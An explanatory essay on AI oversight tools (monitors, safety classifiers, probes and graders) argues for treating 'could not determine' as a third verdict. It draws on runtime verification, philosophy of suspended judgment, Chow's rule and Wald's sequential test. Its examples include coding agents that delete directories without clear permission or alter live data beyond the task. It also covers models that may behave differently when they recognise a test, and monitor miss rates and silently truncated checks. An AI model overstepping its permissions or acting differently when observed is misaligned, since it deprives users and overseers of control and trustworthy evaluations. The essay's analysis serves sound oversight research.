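# Treating "could not determine" as a separate verdict in AI oversight

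## How oversight tools reach a verdict

AI oversight is the practice of checking what AI systems do, both before release and in use. People do some of this checking, but software now does much of it, because an AI agent (a language model that acts by running commands and calling other programs) can take hundreds of steps in one session. An *oversight tool* is anything that inspects an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal state and reports on them. Most oversight tools return one of two verdicts, pass or fail. When the evidence available to the tool fits an innocent explanation as well as a guilty one, it supports neither verdict, and the appropriate verdict is *undetermined*.

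Software already makes a large share of these decisions. In August 2026, Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, began to replace the user's approval with an automated check by default in new sessions on most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives as the reason that users approved 97% of the permission requests they saw. In a test with 1,053 paid participants, the company replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The participants refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. If people mostly click "approve", the automated check is often the only careful one, and a case it cannot settle may get no further review.

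### Four kinds of tool

A *monitor* is a tool, usually a language model, that reads what an AI agent does and reports suspected violations. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes monitors that AI companies run over transcripts of their internal agents, with human reviewers judging what the monitors flag. Other monitors work in real time. Claude Code's monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, and returns "block" or "allow" before a command runs.

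A *safety classifier* is a model trained to label prompts, answers or actions as permitted or forbidden. It reads text and returns a label, which is often based on a score. *RealGuard* (2026) tests such models on three tasks: detecting harmful requests, detecting harmful responses, and recognising refusals.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. It takes those numbers as input and returns a score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes need very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations.

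A *grader*, also called an LLM judge, is a language model that marks another model's work. It reads the work together with marking instructions and returns a score, a label, a ranking, a preference or a written rationale (*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026).

The names of these tools overlap in practice (Anthropic calls its monitor a "transcript classifier"), and a verdict depends mostly on what the tool reads. Larger evaluations run one of these tools over many cases and report a rate. For instance, *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by the research organisation METR, describes using a monitor to score transcripts of agents working on software tasks. The way the tool handles doubtful cases affects the reported rate.

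### From evidence to action

All four kinds of tool follow roughly the same chain, from evidence to score, threshold, verdict and action. In the monitors that the AI safety company Apollo Research tests, for example, the evidence is the full transcript of a coding session. Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) prints the instructions, which tell the monitor to describe the context, separate the agent's actions from material that the user pasted in, list and quote each suspicious instance, and then assign a severity from 1 to 10. When Apollo told the models to score without writing out these steps, the average error grew by about a quarter of a point, from roughly one point, which was a larger increase than any other single cut caused.

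Uncertainty can affect the score at this stage without being visible in it. The instructions for leaked passwords and keys list both a production environment and an "unclear environment" as factors that raise the score. A leak into a production environment and a leak into an unknown one can therefore get the same score, and someone who sees only the score can't tell them apart.

Next comes the threshold. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of treating every score of 7 or more as a detection. For a probe, Kramár and colleagues write the rule as a formula, which in simplified form is

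verdict = 1 if score > τ, and 0 otherwise,

where τ is the threshold, 1 means fail and 0 means pass. The formula has no third value. With τ at 0.5, a score of 0.51 and a score of 0.99 produce the same verdict, and 0.49 and 0.51 produce opposite ones.

One of Apollo's cases shows how much a verdict can depend on the threshold. An agent told only to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline and made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. Apollo's reference severity was 8. Of seven models that read the same transcript, one scored it 2, two scored it 5, one 6 and three 7. A threshold of 7 produces three fails and four passes, while lowering it to 5 produces six fails and one pass.

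Developers commonly choose the threshold based on how many false alarms they can tolerate. METR set its threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of the runs in which the agent did only its assigned task. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which covers safety classifiers that judge a user's prompt and the model's answer together, uses a refusal rate of 0.1% on a collection of ordinary chats. Both methods are sensible ways to limit interruptions, but they don't check whether the evidence in a given case was enough to decide it.

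Some tools show no number. The Claude Code monitor begins with a fast filter that outputs only "yes" or "no". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the filter is instructed to "err on the side of blocking", which works like a low threshold. When the filter flags a command, the model reviews the same evidence, reasoning step by step, and again either blocks or allows the command.

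A tool can also have two thresholds. Kramár and colleagues had their probe pass every case below the lower threshold and fail every case above the upper one. They sent the cases in between, about 8% of the total, to a larger language model. This arrangement, in which one tool sends its doubtful cases to another that uses more compute, is a *cascade*. Theirs had a lower error rate than the probe or the language model alone, though with wide error bars. The probe *abstains* on the middle 8%, meaning that it gives neither a pass nor a fail. The cascade as a whole does not abstain, because the language model must pass or fail every case it receives.

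The last step is the action that a person or system takes in response to the tool's verdict, and the same verdict can lead to different actions. In Claude Code, a block sends the agent back to look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and turns to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documents a similar reviewer for Codex, the company's coding agent. It approves or denies actions, but if the review runs out of time, the system reports a timeout separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. The timeout is a third outcome of a sort, but it covers only unfinished checks, so a check that finishes and still cannot tell has to come out as "approve" or "deny".

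### Errors, base rates and coverage

A two-verdict tool can make a *miss*, passing a real violation, or a *false alarm*, failing something harmless. Anthropic reports that in its tests, the Claude Code monitor missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped (about nine) and raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands (about 40). Lowering one rate tends to raise the other. The fast filter alone missed only 6.6% of the oversteps but raised false alarms on 8.5% of ordinary commands. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) reports that, among a different set of monitors, the best caught 80% to 90% of the true cases when the false alarm rate was held at 5%.

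These rates do not tell a reviewer how far to trust an alarm. For that one needs the *base rate*, the share of all cases that really are violations. Suppose a detector catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 20% of harmless sessions. If 20 sessions in 1,000 are attacks, a base rate of 2%, it catches 16 of them and also flags 196 of the 980 harmless ones, so that an alarm is right about one time in thirteen. With attacks in half the sessions, the same detector would raise 400 true alarms and 100 false ones. The general formula for the share of alarms that are right, called precision, is

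precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F),

where π is the base rate, T the share of violations caught and F the false alarm rate.

Published tests tend to fall at the end of this range that makes detectors look better. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One detector they tested ranked an attacked session above a harmless one about 88% of the time, which is good by the usual measure, but at a base rate of 2% it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a similar drop in precision for a detector of failed agent runs. Precision stayed near 0.97 or above in its test data, where 87% of the runs had failed, but the expected figure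 is 0.25 if 5% of runs fail and 0.06 if 1% do. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of safety monitors' alarms in tests concerned safe runs, depending on the monitor and the dataset.

A score is *calibrated* if it matches frequencies: of 100 cases scored 0.7, about 70 are violations. A tool can rank cases well without being calibrated. If a monitor ranks the worst sessions highest but scores everything two points too low, a reviewer can still use it to find the fifty worst sessions, but one who reviews everything above 8 will miss sessions that should have scored that high. Apollo measures ranking and score level separately for this reason. But its scale measures severity, so a 7 means serious harm, not a 70% chance of harm. A small violation that certainly happened and a grave one that may not have happened could both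 score 4.

*Coverage* is the share of cases on which a tool gives a pass or a fail. The probe in the cascade has a coverage of about 92%. A tool with one threshold has a coverage of 100% by construction if it always returns a score, but it may not. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) used a grader to check 6,920 answers against summaries of the unsafe answer that each question might draw out. The grader returned "true" or "false" for 95% of the answers and an empty label for the other 5%, roughly 350 answers. The analysis counted the empty labels as "false", which raised the coverage from 95% to 100%. The empty labels may have been only formatting failures, but counting them this way has the same form as a *collapse*, which means recording or treating an undetermined case as a pass or as a fail.

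### The deleted directory

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy up a research project, but lets it delete a directory only with the user's prior permission. A monitor later reads the session log. The log contains the agent's request for permission to delete a directory of old results. A storage fault destroyed the next few minutes of the log. After the gap, the log shows the command that deleted the directory. Any reply from the user would have been in the missing part.

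Although the gap is invented, deletions like this have been reported. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that a model running in Codex unexpectedly deleted files, most often because it mistook the user's home directory for a temporary one and removed it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the deletion of saved data during a cleanup as an example of a decision that a user should check. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but misjudged whether something the user wrote earlier actually gave permission for the action.

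In the deleted-directory case, the surviving log is the same whether the user agreed to the deletion, refused, or never replied, so even a better reader of the log could not tell whether the user agreed. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a two-line proof that a rule that uses only the records must return the same verdict for two histories with identical records. If the user agreed in one history and not in the other, either "pass" or "fail" would be wrong for one of them. The same chapter works through a similar case, in which an agent sends an email that needed prior approval and the server log that would show the approval has been lost in a storage migration. Zhao and colleagues give the verdict "undecidable" because the approval is missing from the record but may have been given.

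Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, reach the corresponding result for rules such as "this tool requires prior user approval". If no relevant step in the record contains the approval field, an auditor cannot determine whether the rule was followed, however many other events the log contains. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies similar reasoning to questions such as whether a human was able to intervene. A bare log of actions shows that something happened but omits the facts needed to answer such questions.

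A monitor with two verdicts must still return one of them. Suppose that in past sessions with complete logs, 40 of every 100 deletions that looked like this one lacked permission, so a well-calibrated monitor scores the case 0.4. The verdict is a pass if the threshold is 0.5 and a fail if it is 0.3, even though the directory, the user and the agent are the same. The results then list the pass alongside sessions in which the user plainly agreed, or the fail alongside sessions in which the user plainly refused, and a later reader cannot tell this case apart from those. The monitor also cannot block the command as a precaution, because the directory has already been deleted.

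The proof by Zhao and colleagues does not establish that the monitor should always return "undetermined" here, because it concerns rules that must never give a firm verdict that could be wrong. Working monitors neither meet that standard nor try to. They accept some errors so that they can give an answer. If 99 of every 100 such deletions had turned out to be permitted, many people would accept a pass verdict, although the log would be just as incomplete.

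The case leaves three questions open. Should "could not determine" be a separate verdict, or should tools keep to pass and fail? If it should be separate, how should developers set the thresholds that divide it from the other two? And when a tool counts undetermined cases as passes or fails, how does this affect the people, statistics and later decisions that rely on it?

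## What "could not determine" means and what it is mistaken for

In the deleted-directory case, the user either gave permission or did not. Because the log has a gap, anyone who has only the log cannot tell which. "Undetermined" therefore describes the evidence and does not mean that the deletion was partly permitted.

An exact definition needs a question (usually whether a case breaks a rule), a body of evidence, and a standard for how strongly the evidence must favour an answer. A tool should return "pass" if the evidence supports "no violation" to that standard, "fail" if it supports "violation" to the same standard, and "undetermined" if it supports neither. The verdict on the same event can change if the question, the evidence or the standard changes. For example, a monitor with a backup of the lost minutes could correctly return "pass" for the deletion. With only the damaged log, a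 monitor can determine whether the agent deleted the directory, but not whether it had permission.

Under this definition, a verdict of "undetermined" can be wrong. If the user's approval is in the log and the monitor overlooks it, "undetermined" is as wrong as a false alarm.

### A third verdict in runtime verification

Software engineers met the same problem in *runtime verification*, where a monitor watches a running program and checks it against a formal rule. The monitor has to report before the run is over. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, gave it three verdicts. Given the events so far, the verdict on a rule is

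- true, if every possible continuation satisfies the rule;
- false, if no possible continuation satisfies it;
- inconclusive, otherwise.

This is the definition above with the strictest possible standard, since a single contrary continuation, however unlikely, is enough to withhold a firm verdict.

One of their examples is a rule for C++ programs, which set up shared resources before the main part of the program begins. The rule forbids any thread (a part of the program that runs in parallel) from starting before this initialisation has finished, because that can cause trouble. While the log shows neither a thread starting nor initialisation finishing, the verdict is inconclusive, because either could happen first. The verdict becomes permanently true if initialisation finishes first, and permanently false if a thread starts first.

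A rule might require a backup service to report infinitely often. After a thousand reports, the service could still stop forever, and after a year without reports, it could resume and never stop. Every finite log can continue in a way that satisfies the rule or in a way that breaks it, so the verdict is always inconclusive. Bauer and colleagues call a rule *monitorable* if a verdict of "true" or "false" remains possible after every finite sequence of events. Rules that fail this test are common. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 formulas from a collection of software specifications, and 43 of the monitors (44 elsewhere in the paper) had a single state, which always returned "inconclusive".

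Rewriting a requirement can help a monitor reach a verdict. "Report at least once an hour" becomes false as soon as an hour passes without a report. But a monitor can't confirm that it is true while the service is still running, and the same goes for "the agent never leaks a password". AI monitors mostly avoid this difficulty by judging a single command or a finished session.

An older monitor design merged two situations because neither can lead to a violation. In the first, the rule already holds for good, and in the second, no events can ever settle whether it holds. Merging them does no harm if the monitor only has to raise alarms. Bauer and colleagues kept them apart because the program has satisfied the rule only in the first. In AI oversight terms, the older design counted some undetermined cases as passes.

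Their monitor sees everything that has happened and is uncertain only about the future. An AI monitor may also miss parts of the past. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, covers this case with a monitor that returns "true" or "false" only if that answer holds in every run that would look the same to the observer. Otherwise it returns "?". In Bollig's examples, the error itself is invisible. In one system, a visible signal always follows the error two steps later, so the observer can work out that the error occurred. In another, the visible events are identical with and without the error, so the observer cannot tell whether it occurred, however long they watch.

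### Six reasons for an undetermined verdict

The difference between those two systems matters to whoever has to act on the verdict, because waiting will settle the case in only one of them. In AI oversight, a case can end up undetermined for at least six reasons, which need different fixes.

Often the evidence exists but has not reached the tool. For example, an agent pays an invoice, and the approval is in a ticketing system that the monitor has not queried. Log entries can also arrive late. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) handles this case with a third truth value that represents the monitor's partial knowledge at a given moment. The fix is to fetch the evidence or wait for it. Waiting usually needs a deadline, but the answer may still be unknown when the deadline passes. Bollig describes a system in which a signal always follows an error eventually, but with no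 upper limit on the delay, so the absence of a signal never proves that no error occurred.

Staffel (2024), in *Suspension in Inquiry*, discusses a related puzzle about why the prospect of better evidence seems to give people a good reason to suspend judgment now, although traditional accounts count only present evidence. An oversight tool can mostly avoid the puzzle because its verdict is separate from the resulting action. It can report "pass" on the evidence it has, and the system can still hold the payment until the remaining records arrive.

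Sometimes the evidence is gone for good, as when a storage fault destroys the only copy of a log. The useful fix is to change what the system records, for instance by storing each approval with the command it covers, so that the next such case can be decided. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) gives its monitor a separate outcome for cases where no continuation would satisfy or violate the rule, based on what the monitor can see. The recipient then knows to stop waiting, which would not be clear from a plain "unknown".

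Evidence can also be complete and still conflict. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, uses the example of the claim "face masks cause hypoxia". The evidence provided includes a general refutation for healthy people and a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by patients with lung disease. A panel of AI graders returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96, although the instructions offered "conflicting" as a label. Xu argues that retrieving more evidence cannot repair such an error, because nothing was missing. That seems right for this example, where it is better to split the claim into one about healthy people and one about lung patients. It is less clear for two server logs that conflict over whether a manager approved a payment, because further evidence about which server had a faulty clock could settle the matter. Xu accepts that source quality or additional evidence sometimes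 justifies choosing a side.

In other cases every fact is known and the rule is the problem. Suppose a rule forbids an agent to delete "the user's files" without permission, and the agent deletes a temporary file that it created an hour earlier. The log can't show whether that file belongs to the user. Someone with authority over the rule has to say what it covers, and the tool can then judge the case again. The backup rule about infinitely many reports also belongs here, in a way. No log could be long enough to settle it, so the fix is to rewrite the rule.

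A tool may also be working outside the range in which anyone has tested it. A monitor tested on English coding sessions will still return a score for a session in Finnish, or for an agent that controls laboratory equipment. The session may contain ample evidence, but there is no reason to trust this monitor's reading of it. Raleigh argues in *Suspending is Believing* that people, too, may reasonably suspend judgment when they lack the expertise to draw a conclusion from the evidence in front of them. The main difficulty is noticing the problem, because the score may look ordinary. Developers can then test the monitor on such sessions or hand the case to a tool that has passed such a test.

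Finally, the tool may crash or run out of time. The fix is to run it again, perhaps with more capacity. A timeout is easy to record, but it is harder to spot a check that the system quietly cuts short. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, warn that a system near its resource limit may truncate the context it reads or disable a verifier. If it then reports that it found no problems, a reader cannot tell that part of the check never ran.

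Several of these reasons can apply at once. A monitor that records only "undetermined" leaves the next person to work out whether to wait, query another system, rewrite a rule or restart a process.

### Suspended judgment and half confidence

A crash may not belong on this list, because a crashed tool has not reached any view of the evidence. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, makes the corresponding distinction for people. She imagines two readers who consider whether her mother served on the jury in a bank-robbery trial in 1970. One recognises that he has no relevant evidence and suspends judgment. The other starts to think about it but drops the question when his plumber interrupts him. Neither reader believes that she served or that she did not, yet only the first has suspended judgment. Friedman concludes that suspending judgment is an attitude in its own right and not just the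 absence of belief.

When a monitor times out, the system around it can still record the case as undetermined, since it has no evidence for a pass or a fail, but it should also record that the check never finished.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of attitude suspending judgment is. Raleigh argues that it includes a belief, roughly that one cannot yet tell on one's evidence. In *Suspension of Judgment Is a Question-Directed Attitude* (2024), Friedman argues that it is an attitude toward a question, which the person leaves open, as a curious person does. Matthew McGrath objects that someone can suspend judgment and also give up inquiring. Friedman replies that curiosity, too, need not lead to any investigation. A software verdict does not depend on who is right, but it more closely resembles Raleigh's belief, because a claim about what the evidence shows can be checked against the evidence.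 Friedman's account fits the deleted-directory log, which leaves one question open and settles others.

Suspending judgment is not the same as assigning a probability of 0.5, as an example in *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts* (del Rio, 2022) suggests. In a large lottery where winning tickets outnumber losing tickets by one, a ticket holder should be slightly more than 50% confident of winning, but it still seems right to suspend judgment on whether the ticket has won.

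del Rio sets out Friedman's argument that widening 0.5 to a band such as 0.3 to 0.7 does not solve the problem. Suppose someone has no evidence about ten unrelated claims and gives each a probability of 0.5. The probability that all ten are true is then 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the probability that at least one is true is about 0.999. The person still has no evidence about either combined claim and may reasonably suspend judgment on both. Adding more claims brings the two probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 and 1, so the band would have to cover everything strictly between 0 and 1, and only certainty would count as belief. del Rio finds that too demanding, since a person can reasonably believe that a particular ticket in a million-ticket raffle will lose while giving this a probability of 0.999999.

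The same arithmetic causes trouble in oversight. Suppose a session contains 200 steps whose logs are lost, and in past sessions 1% of such steps broke a rule. A well-calibrated tool that fails anything scoring above 0.5 gives each step a score of 0.01 and passes it. If the steps are independent, the probability that at least one broke a rule is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.87, so the tool fails the session even though it passed every step and has no record of what happened in any of them.

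Probabilities can still be useful. If a developer accepts past frequencies as sufficient evidence, "undetermined" becomes a band of scores between two cut-offs, which need not be evenly spaced around 0.5. But a score of 0.4 could come from a careful reading of a full but ambiguous log or only from what happened in other sessions, and the band doesn't distinguish between them. To preserve that difference, the tool has to report what evidence it found as well as its estimated probability of a violation.

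### Severity, partial passes, silence and refusals

A middling score on a severity scale like Apollo Research's also does not mean that the monitor was unsure. The hypothetical examples of deletions below differ in harm, probability and the state of the evidence.

| Deletion | Harm if forbidden (1–10) | Probability it was forbidden | Verdict on permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old results; the log shows a refusal | 3 | close to 1 | fail |
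| Only copy of the data; the log shows consent | 9 | close to 0 | pass |
| Old results; the reply is lost | 3 | 0.4 | undetermined |
| Only copy of the data; the reply is lost | 9 | 0.4 | undetermined |

An operator would probably treat the last two deletions very differently, and with good reason, but the evidence about whether each was permitted is equally poor.

Mascle, Neider and colleagues (2018), in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, built a monitor that reports both the degree of violation and the state of the evidence. Their example is a drone that should stay stable throughout its mission but has a shaky take-off in bad weather. An ordinary monitor returns "false" and never changes its verdict. Theirs gives a separate verdict of "true", "false" or "?" on each of four questions of decreasing strictness. Once the drone has steadied, "stable the whole time" is false and "stable at some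 point" is true. "Stable from some point on" and "stable again and again without end" are both still "?", because they depend on the rest of the flight. By this graded measure, every formula that Bauer and colleagues had considered was monitorable. This is because the monitor also answers weaker questions, and those answers do not settle the original strict ones.

A partial pass can likewise be fully determined. If an agent had permission to delete two directories and deleted three, the evidence supports two passes and one fail. If the log shows permission for two but the reply about the third is missing, there are two passes and one undetermined case. When a tool combines the results under the rule that every deletion needs permission, one clear fail makes the whole session a fail, even if other replies are lost. Two passes and a lost reply leave the session undetermined, and an average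 score of two thirds would hide that difference.

"Nothing found" is perhaps the easiest result to misread, because it supports a pass only to the extent that the search would have found a violation if there had been one. In one of Bollig's two systems, a visible signal follows every error two steps later, so an observer who has seen no signal knows that no error occurred up to two steps ago and is unsure only about the most recent steps. In the other, the visible events are the same with or without an error, so even a thousand steps of observation give no evidence about whether one occurred. A monitor that searches a transcript for leaked passwords can give a meaningful "nothing found" if the transcript is complete, but not if the logging system removed the command outputs.

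The word "abstain" causes another confusion. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on abstention in language models, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query. It says a model should abstain fully if the query cannot be answered, if the model has no confidence in its answer, or if the query or answer conflicts with human values. This is a sensible way to study chatbots, where the user sees a refusal in each case. But a model that declines to explain how to make a poison may know the answer, so an overseer cannot infer from a refusal alone that the evidence was insufficient. Refusals can also occur in oversight itself, as when a grader refuses to mark a transcript because the content is violent. The grader has then given no verdict, and the refusal should not be recorded as a fail.

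### Two test cases

In the deleted-directory case, the verdict is "undetermined" unless past frequencies alone can meet the chosen standard. Why it is undetermined depends on which sources the monitor is allowed to use. If it can use only the log, the evidence is permanently missing. If it can also ask the user, it might obtain more evidence, though the user could misremember or have an interest in denying that they permitted a deletion that turned out badly. A developer who classifies the evidence as permanently missing without considering the user has given up too early.

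The definition is harder to apply when a model may have known it was being tested. Suppose a model refuses to help with a planned crime in all of 1,000 trials. The verdict on whether it refused in those trials is "pass", but developers usually want to know whether it would also refuse in ordinary use. If the model recognised the trials as tests, it might always refuse, or it might refuse only when it thinks it is being observed, and more trials of the same kind would not show which. Trials that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use might, as might records of what it does after release, so at least some of the missing evidence can be obtained.

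Runtime verification's strict standard withholds a verdict if even one contrary possibility remains. Under that standard, no safety test could ever support a pass, because it is always possible that the model recognised the test. A usable standard must require some positive reason to think that the model recognised these particular tests and that this could have changed its behaviour, such as remarks in its reasoning that it is probably being tested. How much of that evidence should turn a pass into "undetermined" depends on how much harm a wrong pass would do, so the definition alone cannot set the threshold.

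## When withholding a verdict costs less than guessing

One way to set the thresholds for an undetermined verdict is to compare the consequences of each option. Passing a doubtful case risks a miss, and failing it risks a false alarm. *Deferring* it, which means handing it to a reviewer or collecting more evidence, takes time and effort. C. K. Chow worked out the resulting rule for pattern-recognition machines in papers published in 1957 and 1970.

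### Chow's rule

Let p be the probability that a case is a violation, M the cost of a miss, F the cost of a false alarm (not its rate, as in the formula for precision) and D the cost of deferring. Correct verdicts cost nothing. The expected costs are then

- pass: pM
- fail: (1 − p)F
- defer: D

Deferring is cheaper than passing when pM > D, which means p > D/M. It is cheaper than failing when (1 − p)F > D, which means p < 1 − D/F. Deferring is therefore the cheapest option when

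D/M < p < 1 − D/F.

Suppose a miss costs 100, a false alarm 4 and a deferral 1. The band runs from 0.01 to 0.75.

| p | Cost of passing | Cost of failing | Cost of deferring | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 3.98 | 1 | pass |
| 0.04 | 4 | 3.84 | 1 | defer |
| 0.4 | 40 | 2.4 | 1 | defer |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.4 | 1 | fail |

The deferral band sits low because a miss counts 25 times as much as a false alarm. Deferring helps most near p = 0.04, where passing and failing have about the same expected loss. A case with that score is almost certainly harmless, but reviewing it reduces expected loss by about 2.85, compared with 1 for a case at 0.5.

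Textbooks often give the rule for equal error costs. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), both errors cost 1 and a deferral costs c, so the band runs from c to 1 − c, or from 0.2 to 0.8 if c is 0.2. A tool using this rule only has to determine whether p is below, inside or above the band, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same verdict.

As D rises, the two edges of the band move towards each other. They meet when D/M = 1 − D/F, which gives

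D = MF/(M + F).

With these values of M and F, deferring is never the cheapest option once it costs 400/104, or about 3.85. A third verdict then does not help in deciding what to do, and the tool needs only one cut-off, at p = F/(M + F), or about 0.04.

When a miss is far worse than a false alarm, deferring beats guessing only if the loss from a deferral (D) is below a limit just under the loss from a false alarm (F). If a wrong block only makes a coding agent try another route, F is small, so a third verdict is seldom worth using.

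### What a deferral costs

D includes the reviewer's time and the harm caused by delay. If an agent sits idle overnight waiting for an answer, the delay alone may do more harm than a wrong block. D also includes the reviewer's own errors, which Chow's simple version leaves out.

Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test only if it is in between. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks.

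The same calculation works for a fallible reviewer. Let c be the cost of time and delay, s the share of violations that the reviewer catches, and f the share of harmless cases that the reviewer wrongly fails. The cost of deferring becomes

D = c + p(1 − s)M + (1 − p)fF.

Comparing this with pM and (1 − p)F gives the new edges of the band:

- lower edge: (c + fF) / (sM + fF)
- upper edge: ((1 − f)F − c) / ((1 − f)F + (1 − s)M)

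*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives these formulas in medical notation. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of violations and wrongly fails 5% of harmless cases, with c = 1 and the other costs as before. The band shrinks from 0.01–0.75 to about 0.013–0.20. The upper edge falls most because the reviewer passes a tenth of the violations, at a cost of 100 each. For a case with a 0.4 probability of being a violation, deferring now costs 5.12 and failing costs 2.4, so the tool should fail the case without consulting the reviewer.

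Böttcher and Felder also show that the greatest possible gain from a test depends on s − f, which statisticians call the Youden index. In the notation used here, a review is worth paying for at some value of p only if

c < (s − f) × MF/(M + F).

The participants in Anthropic's test of permission requests had an s of 0.136. Even if people like them never refused a harmless command, asking them would be worth at most 0.52 at the costs above. If asking costs 1, the tool does better by deciding alone.

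Three-way decision theory, which Yiyu Yao developed from work on classification in the 1990s, uses the same construction. It sorts cases into accept, reject and a boundary region between them, using two thresholds calculated from the losses for each outcome. A common illustration is a cook who has five eggs in a bowl and doubts the sixth. The cook can add it, throw it away, or crack it into a second bowl, which only adds some washing-up. The general version allows the loss from deferral to differ between violations and harmless cases, so it includes the fallible reviewer as a special case.

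The reviewer can also be a stronger model. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a junior model that can hand a task to a senior one. If the senior is right with probability q, the handover costs γ and a wrong answer costs L, then at the end of its work the junior should hand over only if its own chance of being right is below

q − γ/L.

If the senior is right 90% of the time (q = 0.9) and a handover is a twentieth as bad as a wrong answer, the threshold is 0.85. A junior that is 88% likely to be right should therefore answer, but it should hand the case over if the senior is infallible. The formula treats the senior's accuracy as independent of the evidence the junior has seen. That is probably optimistic, since a case that confuses a small model may well confuse a larger one.

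Each deferral can also make the next one less useful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a fixed number of reviews and then gets steadily worse. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the safest policy escalated 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything let 57% through. The simulation assumes the decline in reliability, so these figures don't measure real reviewers. They still show that a fixed D can mislead, because its true value may depend on how many other cases the tool defers.

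### Wald's sequential test

A tool can also defer by gathering more evidence itself. The standard method for this grew out of a Navy problem in the Second World War, recounted in QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*. To compare two projectile designs, statisticians fixed a number of paired firings in advance, say 1,000. They called design A superior if it won more than 53% of them and B superior if A won less than 47%. Anything in between left the question open. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that this could waste ammunition, because an experienced officer would often see the answer after a few hundred rounds. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis took the problem to Abraham Wald.

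*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, still uses the older, fixed-size kind of test. It runs an agent a set number of times and computes a confidence interval for its pass rate. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, "fail" if it is all below, and "inconclusive" otherwise. In one example, the required rate is 0.85 and the interval starts at 0.789, so the verdict is inconclusive. This protects against a premature pass, but the rule does not weigh the cost of more runs against the harm from a wrong verdict.

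In Wald's test, the tester decides after every observation whether to accept a hypothesis, reject it or continue. Suppose the tester wants to know whether an agent leaks a password in 5% of runs, which is tolerable, or in 20%, which is not. The tester tracks the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the results so far would be if the leak rate were 20% than if it were 5%. The ratio starts at 1. Each leak multiplies it by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84.

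The tester also chooses two tolerated error rates. Let α be the chance of failing a tolerable agent and β the chance of passing an intolerable one. Wald's approximate boundaries are

- fail when the ratio reaches A = (1 − β)/α
- pass when the ratio falls to B = β/(1 − α)

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, A is 18 and B is about 0.105. If the first three runs leak, the ratio is 64 and the agent fails. If the first fourteen runs are clean, the ratio is about 0.09 and the agent passes. If the first run leaks, the agent then needs 22 clean runs to pass.

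QuantEcon simulated the test with the same two target error rates on a different problem, in which the two hypotheses were easy to tell apart. The test stopped after 1.59 observations on average, and the actual error rates were 0.012 and 0.022, well below the targets. It needs more observations when the hypotheses are closer together. It also works poorly when neither hypothesis is true. If the agent really leaks in 10% of runs, the evidence from leaks and clean runs nearly cancels out, and the test eventually passes or fails the agent by accepting one of two incorrect leak rates.

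Wald's test and Chow's rule are closely related. MIT lecture notes, *Proof of optimality of the SPRT* (2003), show that the lowest achievable cost at any moment is, in the notation used here, the smallest of pM, (1 − p)F and r(p), where r(p) is the expected cost of taking at least one more observation and then proceeding in the best way. So r(p) takes the place of D. An exercise in the notes sets both error costs at $20, the price of an observation at $1 and r(p) at 1 + 5p(1 − p) dollars. With these values, the tester should continue when p is between about 0.065 and 0.935. As before, the band vanishes when r(p) at the break-even point reaches MF/(M + F).

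An observation is worth making only if some possible result would change the decision. Shaikh compares this to stock options. New evidence leaves p unchanged on average, just as a stock's expected price may stay flat, but the chance to act on a large move still has value. In the case of the deleted directory, rereading the same damaged log does not give the monitor new observations.

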